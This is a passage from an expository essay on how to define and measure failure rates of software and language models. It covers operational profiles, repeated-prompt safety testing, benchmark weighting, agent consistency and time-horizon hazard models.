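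Finally, Daniels and Tudor compare running one copy of a program for a million hours with running a million copies for an hour each. Both supply a million hours, but the second gives no assurance that the program will run for two hours. Ladkin restates the comparison in terms of trials and concludes that a million trials of one copy are practically the same process as one trial each of a million copies. That is correct if every trial starts afresh, but the objection still holds for a program that slowly fills up its memory and crashes on the second day.

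The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how often its conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor accept that constant probability may be a fair assumption for a safety interlock that stores nothing between uses. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that little safety-related software, if any, has no internal state, though they think one can often treat it as if it had none. Neither paper gives a count of how many real systems qualify. Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematical proof of correctness as the better method, and Tudor's company sells a tool for it, while Ladkin is defending work that Daniels and Tudor had criticised by name. Ladkin has the stronger logical argument, because a method does not become flawed when people apply it to cases it excludes. But Daniels and Tudor are right that people misapply it, and Ladkin and Littlewood report the same from assessors whose clients just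 want to put in the numbers.

### What standards bodies and regulators do

Standards bodies disagree about whether software can have a failure probability. RTCA, which publishes the aviation software standard DO-178C, sets levels of rigour for developing software but warns that meeting a level does not give the software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor report that RTCA gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

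The International Electrotechnical Commission is more accepting of probability in IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard defines four safety integrity levels by how often a safety function may fail. At the strictest level, a function that acts only when needed must fail on fewer than one demand in ten thousand. The Commission recommends probabilistic testing of software, and an informative (non-binding) annex sets out how much failure-free operation supports each level.

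The standards differ less in practice. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 sets a reliability requirement for the whole safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the reliability of the software in it. Developers follow recommended methods instead, much as they do in aviation. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few.

Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation approach by pointing to its results. They say that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. That record is impressive, but it uses the narrow standard of failure, which excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because the software involved did what its requirements specified. The argument is also statistical, since they infer from nearly thirty years of flights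 that software developed this way will remain safe.

Nuclear regulators want a failure probability for software because they use probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other parts into the probability of an accident, and the calculation has to include digital control systems. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) acknowledges a controversy over whether software fails randomly. It still accepts the use of software failure probabilities, because an analyst who leaves software out of the assessment in effect assumes that it never fails. The analyst could instead assume that it always fails and design the plant to survive that, or give up probabilistic assessment, which the report treats as impractical.

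The committee also concluded that assigning failure probabilities to software is not substantially different from assigning them to many other rare events. Leveson, a committee member, did not agree. The committee's practical argument shows that a rough number can be more useful than none, but not that the number is accurate.

Sixteen years later there was still no agreed way to obtain one, according to the foreword of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013). Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory were developing two methods for the Commission. One estimates the number of defects from the quality of the development work, then combines that estimate with the operating environment that could trigger them. The other tests the software on conditions drawn from accident scenarios. According to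 a Commission record, a subcommittee was sceptical about translating fault density into failure rates when the researchers presented further work on both methods. The testing method avoids that step because it builds the context of use into the tests.

### How much of the context to describe

Even if the conditions for a Bernoulli process hold, somebody has to decide which runs of the program to group together. Ladkin illustrates this with a healthy man of 60 who is about to take two steps forward. If he is standing on the edge of a fifty-storey building, his chance of dying is close to 100%. At a tram stop it depends on the trams, and on his lawn it is the small chance that a man of his age suffers a fatal medical event in those seconds. Nobody can sensibly give a figure without knowing where he is.

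Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. A single event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the event itself makes one class the right one.

A deterministic program has a failure rate of either 0 or 1 if the description of its use includes the exact input, the starting state and everything else that affects the run. If nothing about its use is specified, it has no failure rate. A rate between 0 and 1 requires a description that fixes some of the conditions and lets others vary with known frequencies.

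The same program can have very different exact failure rates, depending on which inputs its user chooses. The faulty program that adds when it should multiply is right only for 0 and 0 and for 2 and 2. If a user picks both numbers at random from 0 to 9, there are 100 equally likely pairs, and the program fails on 98 of them. If the user picks at random from only 0 and 2, it fails on half the pairs. If the user multiplies only 2 by 2, it never fails.

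A die behaves in the same way. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) imagine a robot hand throwing a die in a closed room. Someone could calculate which face would come up if they knew the die's exact position, speed and spin at release, and the movement of the air. The probability of each face is one in six only when the description gives a wide range for each of those quantities. If the ranges are narrow, the probability of a particular face may be close to 0 or 1. They conclude that one can use statistics on a deterministic process as long as its outcome is uncertain, but that calling the probability a physical property of the die goes too far.

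Somebody chooses how to describe the cases, but the failure rate under that description is a fact. The program that adds fails on 98 of the hundred pairs whatever anyone believes about it. Death rates are similar. The rate for 60-year-old men differs from the rate for 60-year-old smokers, and both rates are facts, but a man who belongs to both groups can't ask for his own rate without saying which group he means. In the same way, the company with the billing assistant can ask what share of last year's messages the assistant answered badly, and what share of those in Spanish. The two answers may differ without either being a matter of opinion.

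The company's forecast for next year depends on belief, because somebody must judge how closely next year's messages will resemble the old ones. Singpurwalla's word "personal" suits this kind of forecast. Ladkin and colleagues describe the corresponding theory of probability, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a century ago. It measures a person's probability for an outcome by the odds at which they would bet on it. The theory applies even to settled facts, such as the number of orange sweets in a jar, if the person betting doesn't know them.

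Personal probabilities are not arbitrary, though. Two engineers who study the same large random sample of graded conversations will usually arrive at similar forecasts, unless one of them began with an extreme opinion. Ladkin defends statistical evaluation without claiming that a program has a failure probability built into it, and calls probability "An interpretation, not an inherence". So Singpurwalla's critics can agree that "the failure rate of this program" has no definite value when no use is specified. That doesn't mean an engineer who specifies a use can pick any number.

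### What changes when the program samples its answers

Unlike the programs in this dispute, a language model can have a failure probability strictly between 0 and 1 on a single prompt.

Suppose that the prompt x, the configuration and the requirement are all fixed. For each possible answer y, let p(y | x) be the probability that the configuration produces y in reply to x. Let f(x, y) be 1 if y fails the requirement and 0 if it meets it. Then

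q(x) = the sum, over all possible answers y, of p(y | x) × f(x, y).

q(x) is the total probability of all the answers that would count as failures. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to dispute a charge. The configuration gives the correct answer, "sixty days", 99% of the time and "thirty days" the rest of the time, so q(x) is 0.01. If a lawyer asks the same question but also needs the provision that sets the deadline, "sixty days" alone is a failure too, so q(x) is 1. The answers have the same probabilities in both cases, and only f differs.

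The formula for a run of independent tasks also applies to repeated draws on one prompt. If q(x) is 0.01, 100 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one failure, but a tester who sends the prompt only three times has a 97% chance of seeing no failures.

A computer usually makes these random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Ladkin and colleagues use such generators as an example of software that is deterministic but unpredictable in practice. If the description of a run included the seed, the failure rate would in principle go back to 0 or 1. But users neither choose nor see the seed, and for almost any purpose it is natural to leave it out. The operator's settings also fix how probable each token is, whereas finding out how often customers ask about late fees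 requires studying the customers.

Ladkin's urn chapter already allows for programs with a random step. One can split the program at that step into a branch for each possible result, and each branch takes the probability of its result. Ladkin warns that the number of branches may become very large if there are many such steps. A language model makes 300 random draws to produce a 300-token answer, each from a great many tokens, so nobody can list its branches. A tester can still estimate q(x) by sending the same prompt many times in fresh sessions and counting the failures.

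Several of the conditions for a Bernoulli process are easier to meet here than with ordinary software. The input is the same each time, so its distribution can't change, and a fresh session has no memory of earlier ones. Other conditions still need checking. The operator must not change the configuration partway through, and effects in the shared computers that run the model may make one answer depend on another. The grader must also recognise every failure, which is hard for a person or a model judging free text.

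### An experiment with repeated prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this approach to safety tests, which commonly send each prompt only once or a few times. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of requests that a model should mostly refuse, sorted into risk categories such as fraud, privacy violations and weapons. The main experiment tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories. These models are small or older, so the rates don't describe the strongest current systems.

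Broadwater varied the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable one. Broadwater first sent each prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate ordinary practice, and then 100 times at 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, classified each reply as safe and coherent, harmful, incoherent, or lacking an explicit refusal. Broadwater checked 100 of these classifications by hand.

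More randomness did not reliably cause more failures. In a preliminary experiment on a different set of prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose with temperature, from about 5.5% at 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. But in the main experiment the rates for Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen hardly changed, and the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%. The effect depends on the model's most probable answer. If that answer is acceptable, extra randomness can only introduce failures, but if it is bad, extra randomness may produce a better one.

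The definition of failure made a much larger difference. Broadwater calculated two models' failure rates at temperature 0 under three increasingly broad definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

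Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS under every definition of failure, but the ratio between their rates ranges from 2.5 to 11.4 depending on the definition, even though the outputs are the same. Gemma often failed to refuse explicitly, and the judge was told to count this as a failure even if the model had steered a harmful request towards something safe. GPT-OSS sometimes produced gibberish, which is harmless as a response to a request for help with fraud but would be a failure in a billing service. The right definition depends on what the operator needs from the model.

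Broadwater also argues that shallow testing hides differences between models. With three draws per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, but with 100 draws their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Something besides the number of draws must have differed between the two tests, because extra draws make an average more precise but don't push it in one direction. The scoring rule gives half a point to a reply that lacks an explicit refusal and nothing to a harmful or incoherent one. Applying it to the replies from the 100-draw test gives Gemma about 0.88, well below 0.978, although the prompts and the temperature were the same.

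Repeated draws are better at finding prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deeper test than in the shallow one. An average rate hides how failures are spread across prompts. A rate of 5.5% could mean that the model fails 5.5% of the time on every prompt, or that it always fails on 5.5% of the prompts and never on the rest. Asking again will usually fix a bad answer in the first case but never in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated draws of each prompt.

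Repeated draws, however, cannot establish the failure rate over the prompts that a model's users will send. At temperature 0, Gemma failed on about 5.5% of draws in the preliminary experiment and 19.5% in the main one, which used different prompts. Broadwater uses the larger figure to estimate about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, and rightly adds that such estimates hold only for the conditions tested. The estimate would apply to a service whose users sent requests like the test prompts, divided equally among fraud, weapons and the other 16 categories. Sending the same 90 prompts another thousand times would make the 19.5% more precise, but it would not show how often a billing assistant's customers send such requests.

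## The failure rate as an average over a pattern of use

Suppose the billing company has chosen a configuration and a grader, so that every possible message x has a definite failure probability q(x). To calculate how often the service will fail, the company also needs P(x), the share of messages that are exactly x.

Out of 100,000 messages, about 100,000 × P(x) will be x, and the assistant will fail on a fraction q(x) of those. Adding up the failures for every message and dividing by 100,000 gives the profile-weighted failure rate:

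F(P) = the sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × q(x).

P(x) describes the customers, and switching to another model would not change it. q(x) describes how the configuration does against a given requirement, and new customers with the same requirement would not change it. With some invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Message | Share of messages | Chance of failure | Failures per 1,000 messages |
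|---|---|---|---|
| How much is the late fee? | 70% | 1% | 7 |
| How long do I have to dispute a charge? | 25% | 2% | 5 |
| You charged me twice (with a screenshot) | 5% | 30% | 15 |

The failure rate is 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%, and more than half of the failures come from the rarest type of message, those about double charges. If a billing error tripled the share of these messages to 15%, and the share of questions about late fees fell to 60%, the failure rate would rise to 5.6% with no change to the assistant.

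The profile matters only because a system fails more often on some inputs than on others.

### Musa's operational profiles

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, set out a systematic way to determine a profile, first in the conference paper *The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (1992) and then in the article *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). Musa wanted developers to divide their effort among a system's functions according to how much people would use each one. Testers can also pick test cases in proportion to use, so that the most used functions have been tested the most whenever testing has to stop.

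In course slides, Musa (1999) defines a profile as the complete set of a system's functions, each with its probability of occurring. Musa's example is a telephone service in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls, 17% are unanswered voice calls, 15% are faxes, and the rest are other operations.

This profile lists kinds of operation because nobody could list every possible call. The formula still works for kinds of input if one multiplies each kind's share of use by its failure rate and adds the results. But each kind's failure rate is itself an average over the inputs within it, so a rate measured on one set of faxes applies to another user only if that user's faxes are similar.

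### Why a count of faults is not a rate

A fault's contribution to the failure rate F(P) of a deterministic program is the share of use that triggers it. A count of faults ignores those shares, so a fault in Adams's study of IBM products that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use counts as much as one that causes failures daily. *Glossary and References* lists the study as *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984).

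Faults this rare can be found when a program has many users. If 5,000 customers run it all year round, a fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running will affect one of them about once a year, and the vendor will hear of it.

The figure of 5,000 years also depends on how IBM's customers used the products. A new customer whose daily work included the trigger could see the same fault every day. Similarly, the Pentium's division fault would produce an error once in thousands of years on Intel's assumptions about use, but once every few weeks on IBM's. Ranking a program's known faults by how much they matter therefore requires knowing how people use the program, although counting them does not.

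### GPT-4o on two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the weighted average to language models in a method they call HIP-LLM. Two of their tests measure reading comprehension. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 9.1% of the BoolQ questions and 44.8% of the RACE-H questions.

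Suppose that 90% of a user's requests are like the BoolQ questions and 10% are like the RACE-H questions. The failure rate is then

0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 44.8% = 12.7%.

If the shares are the other way round, the rate is 41.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, failed on 10.0% of BoolQ and 16.0% of RACE-H, so the mix matters much less for its users. The researchers compared three mixes for both models, and the scores give these failure rates:

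| Share of requests like RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

Moving one percentage point of use from BoolQ to RACE-H adds 0.36 points to GPT-4o's failure rate but only 0.06 points to Sonnet's. An error in the profile therefore changes a model's overall failure rate more when its failure rates on the two kinds of request are further apart.

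The mixes are illustrative, because nobody measured how often real users send either kind of request. The middle mix follows the sizes of the two test sets. GPT-4o's score on RACE-H is also surprisingly low, since the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 82.0% on the same test. GPT-4o may have been that much worse, or the grader may have failed to parse its answers correctly. The arithmetic is the same either way, but under the second explanation the 41.2% would reflect the grader more than the model.

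### When the profile is uncertain

The HIP-LLM method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and sorts each domain into narrower kinds of task. It weights each kind by its share of the domain, and each domain by its share of all use. A company launching a new service doesn't know these shares because it doesn't know what its customers will ask. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that the weights can be fixed numbers or probability distributions, which could represent this uncertainty, but their theorems and experiments use fixed numbers.

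The uncertainty HIP-LLM models is about the success rates. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for what the assessor believes before seeing the test results, and updates it with those results. Assessors seldom have a good reason to choose one exact prior, so HIP-LLM uses a set of them and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. A narrow range means that the choice of prior makes little difference, but it isn't evidence that the weights match anyone's use.

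The researchers also ran simulations with a known true success rate of 58.6%, using three sets of weights: the true weights, the true weights with errors of up to 20%, and weights based on dataset size. With plenty of data, the estimate from a simple Bayesian method without the hierarchy was off by 0.7 percentage points with the true weights, 0.3 with the slightly wrong ones and 0.5 with the dataset weights. The wrong weights did no harm here because they happened to produce almost the same average as the true ones. GPT-4o's results on the reading tests show that this doesn't always happen.

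When nobody can defend precise frequencies, Zhao suggests using a set or range of plausible profiles instead. With only two kinds of request, this is easy to calculate. If the company is confident that between 30% and 60% of requests will be like RACE-H, GPT-4o's failure rate will be between 19.8% and 30.5%, and Sonnet's between 11.8% and 13.6%. The company can therefore choose Sonnet without narrowing the profile further.

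Averaging over the possible profiles is enough to predict the failure rate on a single task, but not to predict the outcome of a run of tasks. Suppose GPT-4o is equally likely to go to either of two teams. RACE-H-like questions make up 10% of one team's requests and 90% of the other's. The expected failure rate is 27%, the same as for an even mix. At a constant rate of 27%, five independent tasks would have a 21% chance of producing no failures. But that chance is 51% for the first team and 7% for the second, so the correct figure is their average, 29%.

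### How the better model can become the worse one

The profile can also change which of two models is better. Suppose that model M fails on 2% of requests of type A and 20% of type B, while model N fails on 5% of type A and 8% of type B. If b is the share of type B, their failure rates are

M: 2% + 18% × b

N: 5% + 3% × b.

The two rates are equal when b is 20%. M fails less often than N when type B makes up less than 20% of use, and more often when type B makes up more than 20%.

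Suppose that type B consists of requests with a long document attached, which make up 5% of messages to the billing desk and 60% of requests from the company's lawyers. At the billing desk, M then fails on 2.9% of requests and N on 5.2%, while in the legal department M fails on 12.8% and N on 6.8%. The company should license M for the billing desk and N for the legal department, but it couldn't learn this from a single league table. A table based on equal numbers of each type would rank N first, even though M fails less often at the billing desk.

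The scores in the HIP-LLM paper include a reversal of this kind. GPT-4o did better than Claude Haiku 3.5 on BoolQ, with 90.9% against 88.3%, but much worse on RACE-H, with 55.2% against 85.9%. GPT-4o therefore has the lower failure rate only if requests like RACE-H make up less than about 8% of use. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper ranks Haiku last of the four models when describing its statistical results for RACE-H, but first in its table of scores.

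### Variation within one kind of request

People can ask for the same thing in many ways, and a model may fail more often on some of them. Zhao calls the thing a person wants done a demand, d, and writes K(x | d) for the share of people with that demand who express it as the exact input x. The failure rate becomes

F(P) = the sum, over all demands d, of P(d) × the sum, over all inputs x, of K(x | d) × q(x).

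An AI system can therefore fail at different rates for two groups of users who want the same things equally often. Suppose the billing assistant fails on 1% of questions written in full sentences and 10% of questions written in abbreviated fragments. Its failure rate will be 1.9% for customers who write full sentences 90% of the time, and 9.1% for customers who do so 10% of the time.

The best-known measurement of this effect is now dated. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, on prompts with a few worked examples, and varied only the formatting. In the most extreme case, the model's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. Zhao points out that this figure doesn't show how often wording causes failures in use, which depends on how often people use the bad formats.

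More recently, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general research tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, and the researchers divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording.

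Many of the models did worse on the paraphrases, some much more than others, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. To illustrate the problem, Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that books the right flight when a customer asks for "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when another asks for "Friday AM". Yet most of the 15 models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data, which one might expect to be harder.

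Their measure isn't directly comparable to the 76 points, because it averages over paraphrases instead of picking out the best and worst. It can also miss changes. If the paraphrases made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the two accuracies would be equal and the agent would get a perfect score. GPT-4o's paraphrases also may not resemble what airline customers type. The study is good evidence that wording still affected many models in 2026, but an airline can't use it to estimate how many extra failures to expect.

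The company with the billing assistant can avoid most of this problem by testing on a random sample of real messages, which already contains its customers' spelling and phrasing in the right proportions. Zhao warns that adding a separate allowance for wording would then count the same variation twice. But if the company writes one tidy version of each common question and weights the results by how often people ask it, the estimate will leave out the effect of wording.

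### What can be said about a model without a profile

Someone who believes that models have failure rates of their own can accept everything so far and still argue that q(x) is a property of the system. Once the configuration and the grader are fixed, q(x) is fixed for each input and doesn't depend on any user's habits. A complete list of these values would fully describe the system, and any user could combine it with their profile to get their own failure rate. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption at each speed and load is a fact about the car, but working out how much fuel it will use in a year requires knowing where its owner drives.

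This argument is correct, and it rules out the view that failure depends entirely on the user. For some people, a single value of q(x) is even enough. If a program sends a model exactly the same prompt every night, its profile puts all the weight on that input, and F(P) equals q(x). But most people keep sending new messages, and because q(x) is sensitive to wording, its value for one message may be a poor guide to the next. The complete list of values is too long for anyone to test, so testers measure a sample of inputs and average the results. The way they choose the sample is itself a profile.

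#### Comparing two models on every input

If one model's q(x) is at least as low as another's on every input, its failure rate is at least as low for every user, because each term in its sum is at least as small. A buyer could then choose between the two models without knowing anything about the profile, but could not tell from the comparison how often either model fails or how much the choice matters.

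No weaker condition guarantees the ranking. If the second model does better on even one input, a user who sends only that input should prefer that model. Few users send only one input, but the M and N example shows that a realistic mix of inputs can also reverse a ranking.

The four tests in the HIP-LLM paper, two on coding and two on reading, suggest how rare such dominance may be. Of the six pairs among its four models, only one has the same winner on all four tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats GPT-4o mini by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. Even that could be luck, because HIP-LLM reports 47.1% for Sonnet on one of the coding tests in another experiment and 45.0% in its main results, a difference larger than most of the margins. Winning on a test's average is also far less than winning on every question in it. These four models were fairly close in ability, though. A much stronger model would beat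 a weak one more consistently, and might then fairly be described as "better for nearly everyone".

#### Guarantees that cover all inputs

If q(x) is zero on every input, F(P) is zero for every profile. Programmers can sometimes prove this for ordinary software, at least for one kind of failure. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces, so that "17+25" gets the same answer however someone spaces it. Users' spacing habits then can't affect the failure rate, although the answer could still be wrong.

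A language model that draws its tokens at random is a poor candidate for such a guarantee. The usual formula for token probabilities gives every token some chance, so in principle the model can produce any text, though the surrounding software can often block it. The billing assistant has no permission to change accounts, so if the permissions work as intended, it will never make an unauthorised change, whatever customers type. Similarly, a program can check the legal assistant's citations against a database of judgments and delete any it doesn't find, so that the assistant doesn't cite cases that don't exist.

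These are the most useful facts one can state without a profile, because they hold even when an attacker looks for the worst input. They are properties of the whole configuration and would not carry over if the model were used in another service. They also cover only failures that a simple rule can recognise. The billing assistant can still give the wrong deadline, and the legal assistant can still cite a real but irrelevant judgment.

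#### The lowest and highest possible rates

F(P) is an average, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of q(x). If a model failed on at most one draw in a thousand for every input, its failure rate would be at most 0.1% for every user, and nobody would need to study the profile.

For a general-purpose language model, though, a user learns very little from these limits. They are likely to be close to 0 and 100%, because the model will almost always answer some trivial question correctly and almost always fail some impossible one.

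Restricting the kinds of request makes the limits more informative. For any mix of the two reading tests, GPT-4o's failure rate must be between 9.1% and 44.8%, and Sonnet's between 10.0% and 16.0%. Even without knowing the mix, a user who does this sort of reading can expect Sonnet to fail on at most roughly one question in six. This assumes that the user's questions resemble those in the tests, so it still requires some knowledge of the use, though less than a full profile would.

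#### Consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how consistently each agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for the models that allow users to set it. If an agent succeeds on a proportion p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The results were then averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark.

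Two agents that each succeed on 60% of attempts can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has a true consistency of only 0.04. With five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. The measurement therefore overstates the consistency of erratic agents. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, and the smaller models were often as consistent as the larger ones or more so.

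Like Broadwater's repeated prompts, a consistency score helps a user judge whether to try again, which a failure rate alone can't do. An airline may also value consistency for its own sake. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, so customers in identical circumstances get different treatment. But a consistency score doesn't measure how often an agent fails, since an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1. More consistency also isn't always better. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

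They measure consistency and robustness instead of a classical failure rate because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. In their view, this leaves no fixed distribution of demands over which to average its failures. That is a fair objection to publishing one failure rate for an agent that anyone can use for anything. The objection is weaker for an agent at an airline's refund desk, because the airline can look up what its customers asked for last year.

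Measuring consistency still requires a profile. An agent can be perfectly consistent on simple cancellations and erratic on changes to a trip with several flights, so its average consistency depends on how many of each the test contains. Rabanser and colleagues weight every task equally, which amounts to assuming that an airline's customers make those 26 requests equally often.

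## Failures of what, and per what

The billing company could report that its assistant fails on 1% of queries. It could also report a rate per conversation, per settled dispute, per customer or per hour of service, but it can't calculate any of these from the 1% alone.

Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of queries, every conversation contains 20 queries, and one failure spoils a conversation. If failures are independent, the assistant spoils about 18% of conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰). If it instead fails only when it loads the wrong customer's account at the start of a conversation, and then gets every reply wrong, it still fails on 1% of queries but spoils only 1% of conversations.

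In 1,000 such conversations, the assistant answers 20,000 queries and fails on about 200 of them:

| How the 200 failures fall | Spoiled conversations | Failures in each spoiled conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in a conversation | 200 | 1 |
| Independently | 182 | 1.1 on average |
| All in the same few conversations | 10 | 20 |

The gap is wider over longer periods. If failures are independent, a customer who has ten of these conversations in a year, sending 200 queries in total, has an 87% chance of meeting at least one failure. If the same few accounts cause all the failures, only 1% of customers may ever meet one. The hourly rate also depends on traffic. A 1% failure rate means five failures an hour at midday, when 500 queries arrive every hour, and one every five hours at night, when 20 arrive.

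Grading each reply is not always enough to tell whether a conversation failed. The assistant may correct a wrong deadline two messages later, or it may give 20 acceptable replies without resolving the customer's problem. Zhao points out that a conversation about a billing dispute can end with an adequate answer, a hand-over to a human, the customer giving up, or a preset length limit. An assessor, Zhao notes, must decide how to count each ending. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 80 end with an adequate answer, 12 with a hand-over, 5 with the customer giving up and 3 with a wrong answer. The failure rate is 3% if only wrong answers count as failures and 20% if everything except an adequate answer does. Leaving out the 17 conversations that ended without an answer makes it 3 in 83, or 3.6%.

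The best unit depends on the decision. A customer with one dispute needs the rate per dispute, while a manager staffing the phones needs to know how many angry callers to expect in an hour.

### Why 2,000 answers can be worth 100

Failures can depend on each other because earlier replies become part of the prompt for later ones, and because separate conversations may involve the same customer, billing error or stored document. If the policy file contains the wrong deadline, every customer who asks about it that day may get a wrong answer.

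This affects tests too. Suppose the company grades 2,000 answers, 20 from each of 100 conversations. If the answers in a conversation always succeed or fail together, the first one reveals the other 19, and the company has really made only 100 observations. In less extreme cases, statisticians use the correlation ρ between the results of two answers in the same conversation. With m answers per conversation and n answers in all, the test is worth about

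n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. Here m is 20 and n is 2,000. If the true failure rate is 1%, the typical error of the estimate grows as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent answers | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 |

Dependence makes the estimate less certain, but doesn't push it up or down on average. An assessor who ignores dependence will claim too much precision. The same problem arises when a tester sends a few prompts many times, as Broadwater did.

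The company would learn more by grading one answer from each of 2,000 conversations. If it can't, it should at least record which answers come from the same conversation, as Zhao recommends, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between conversations.

### How agents' success falls with the length of a task

The task is a natural unit for an agent that works through many steps before delivering anything, but tasks vary widely in length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. They fitted a curve to each agent's success rate at different lengths and calculated its 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

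Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has got. Survival analysts call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the *hazard*. If the hazard is constant and T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

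0.5^(t/T).

This is the earlier formula for n independent tasks, (1 − p)ⁿ, except that n now counts minutes of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks.

Ord's model also predicts that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a factor of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's range of four to six times is entirely above 3.1, so agents seemed to fail on short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts.

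In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on two-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but shortens the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to about 3. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs 99% reliability.

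The falling hazard may be an illusion, as Ord warned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. An agent then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, the average of 90% and 10%, and on 41% of two-hour tasks, the average of 81% and 1%. The hazard on each kind of task is constant, but the second hour looks much safer than the first because most of the runs that survive the first hour are on easy tasks.

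Ruiqi Zhao (2026), not the Zhao cited so far, proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any of METR's curves that are not too steep. More data of the same kind can't show whether the hazard is constant within each task, but repeated runs can help. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is also 41%. For any mixture of constant hazards, this chance equals the success rate on tasks twice as long, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard is probably rising during the task.

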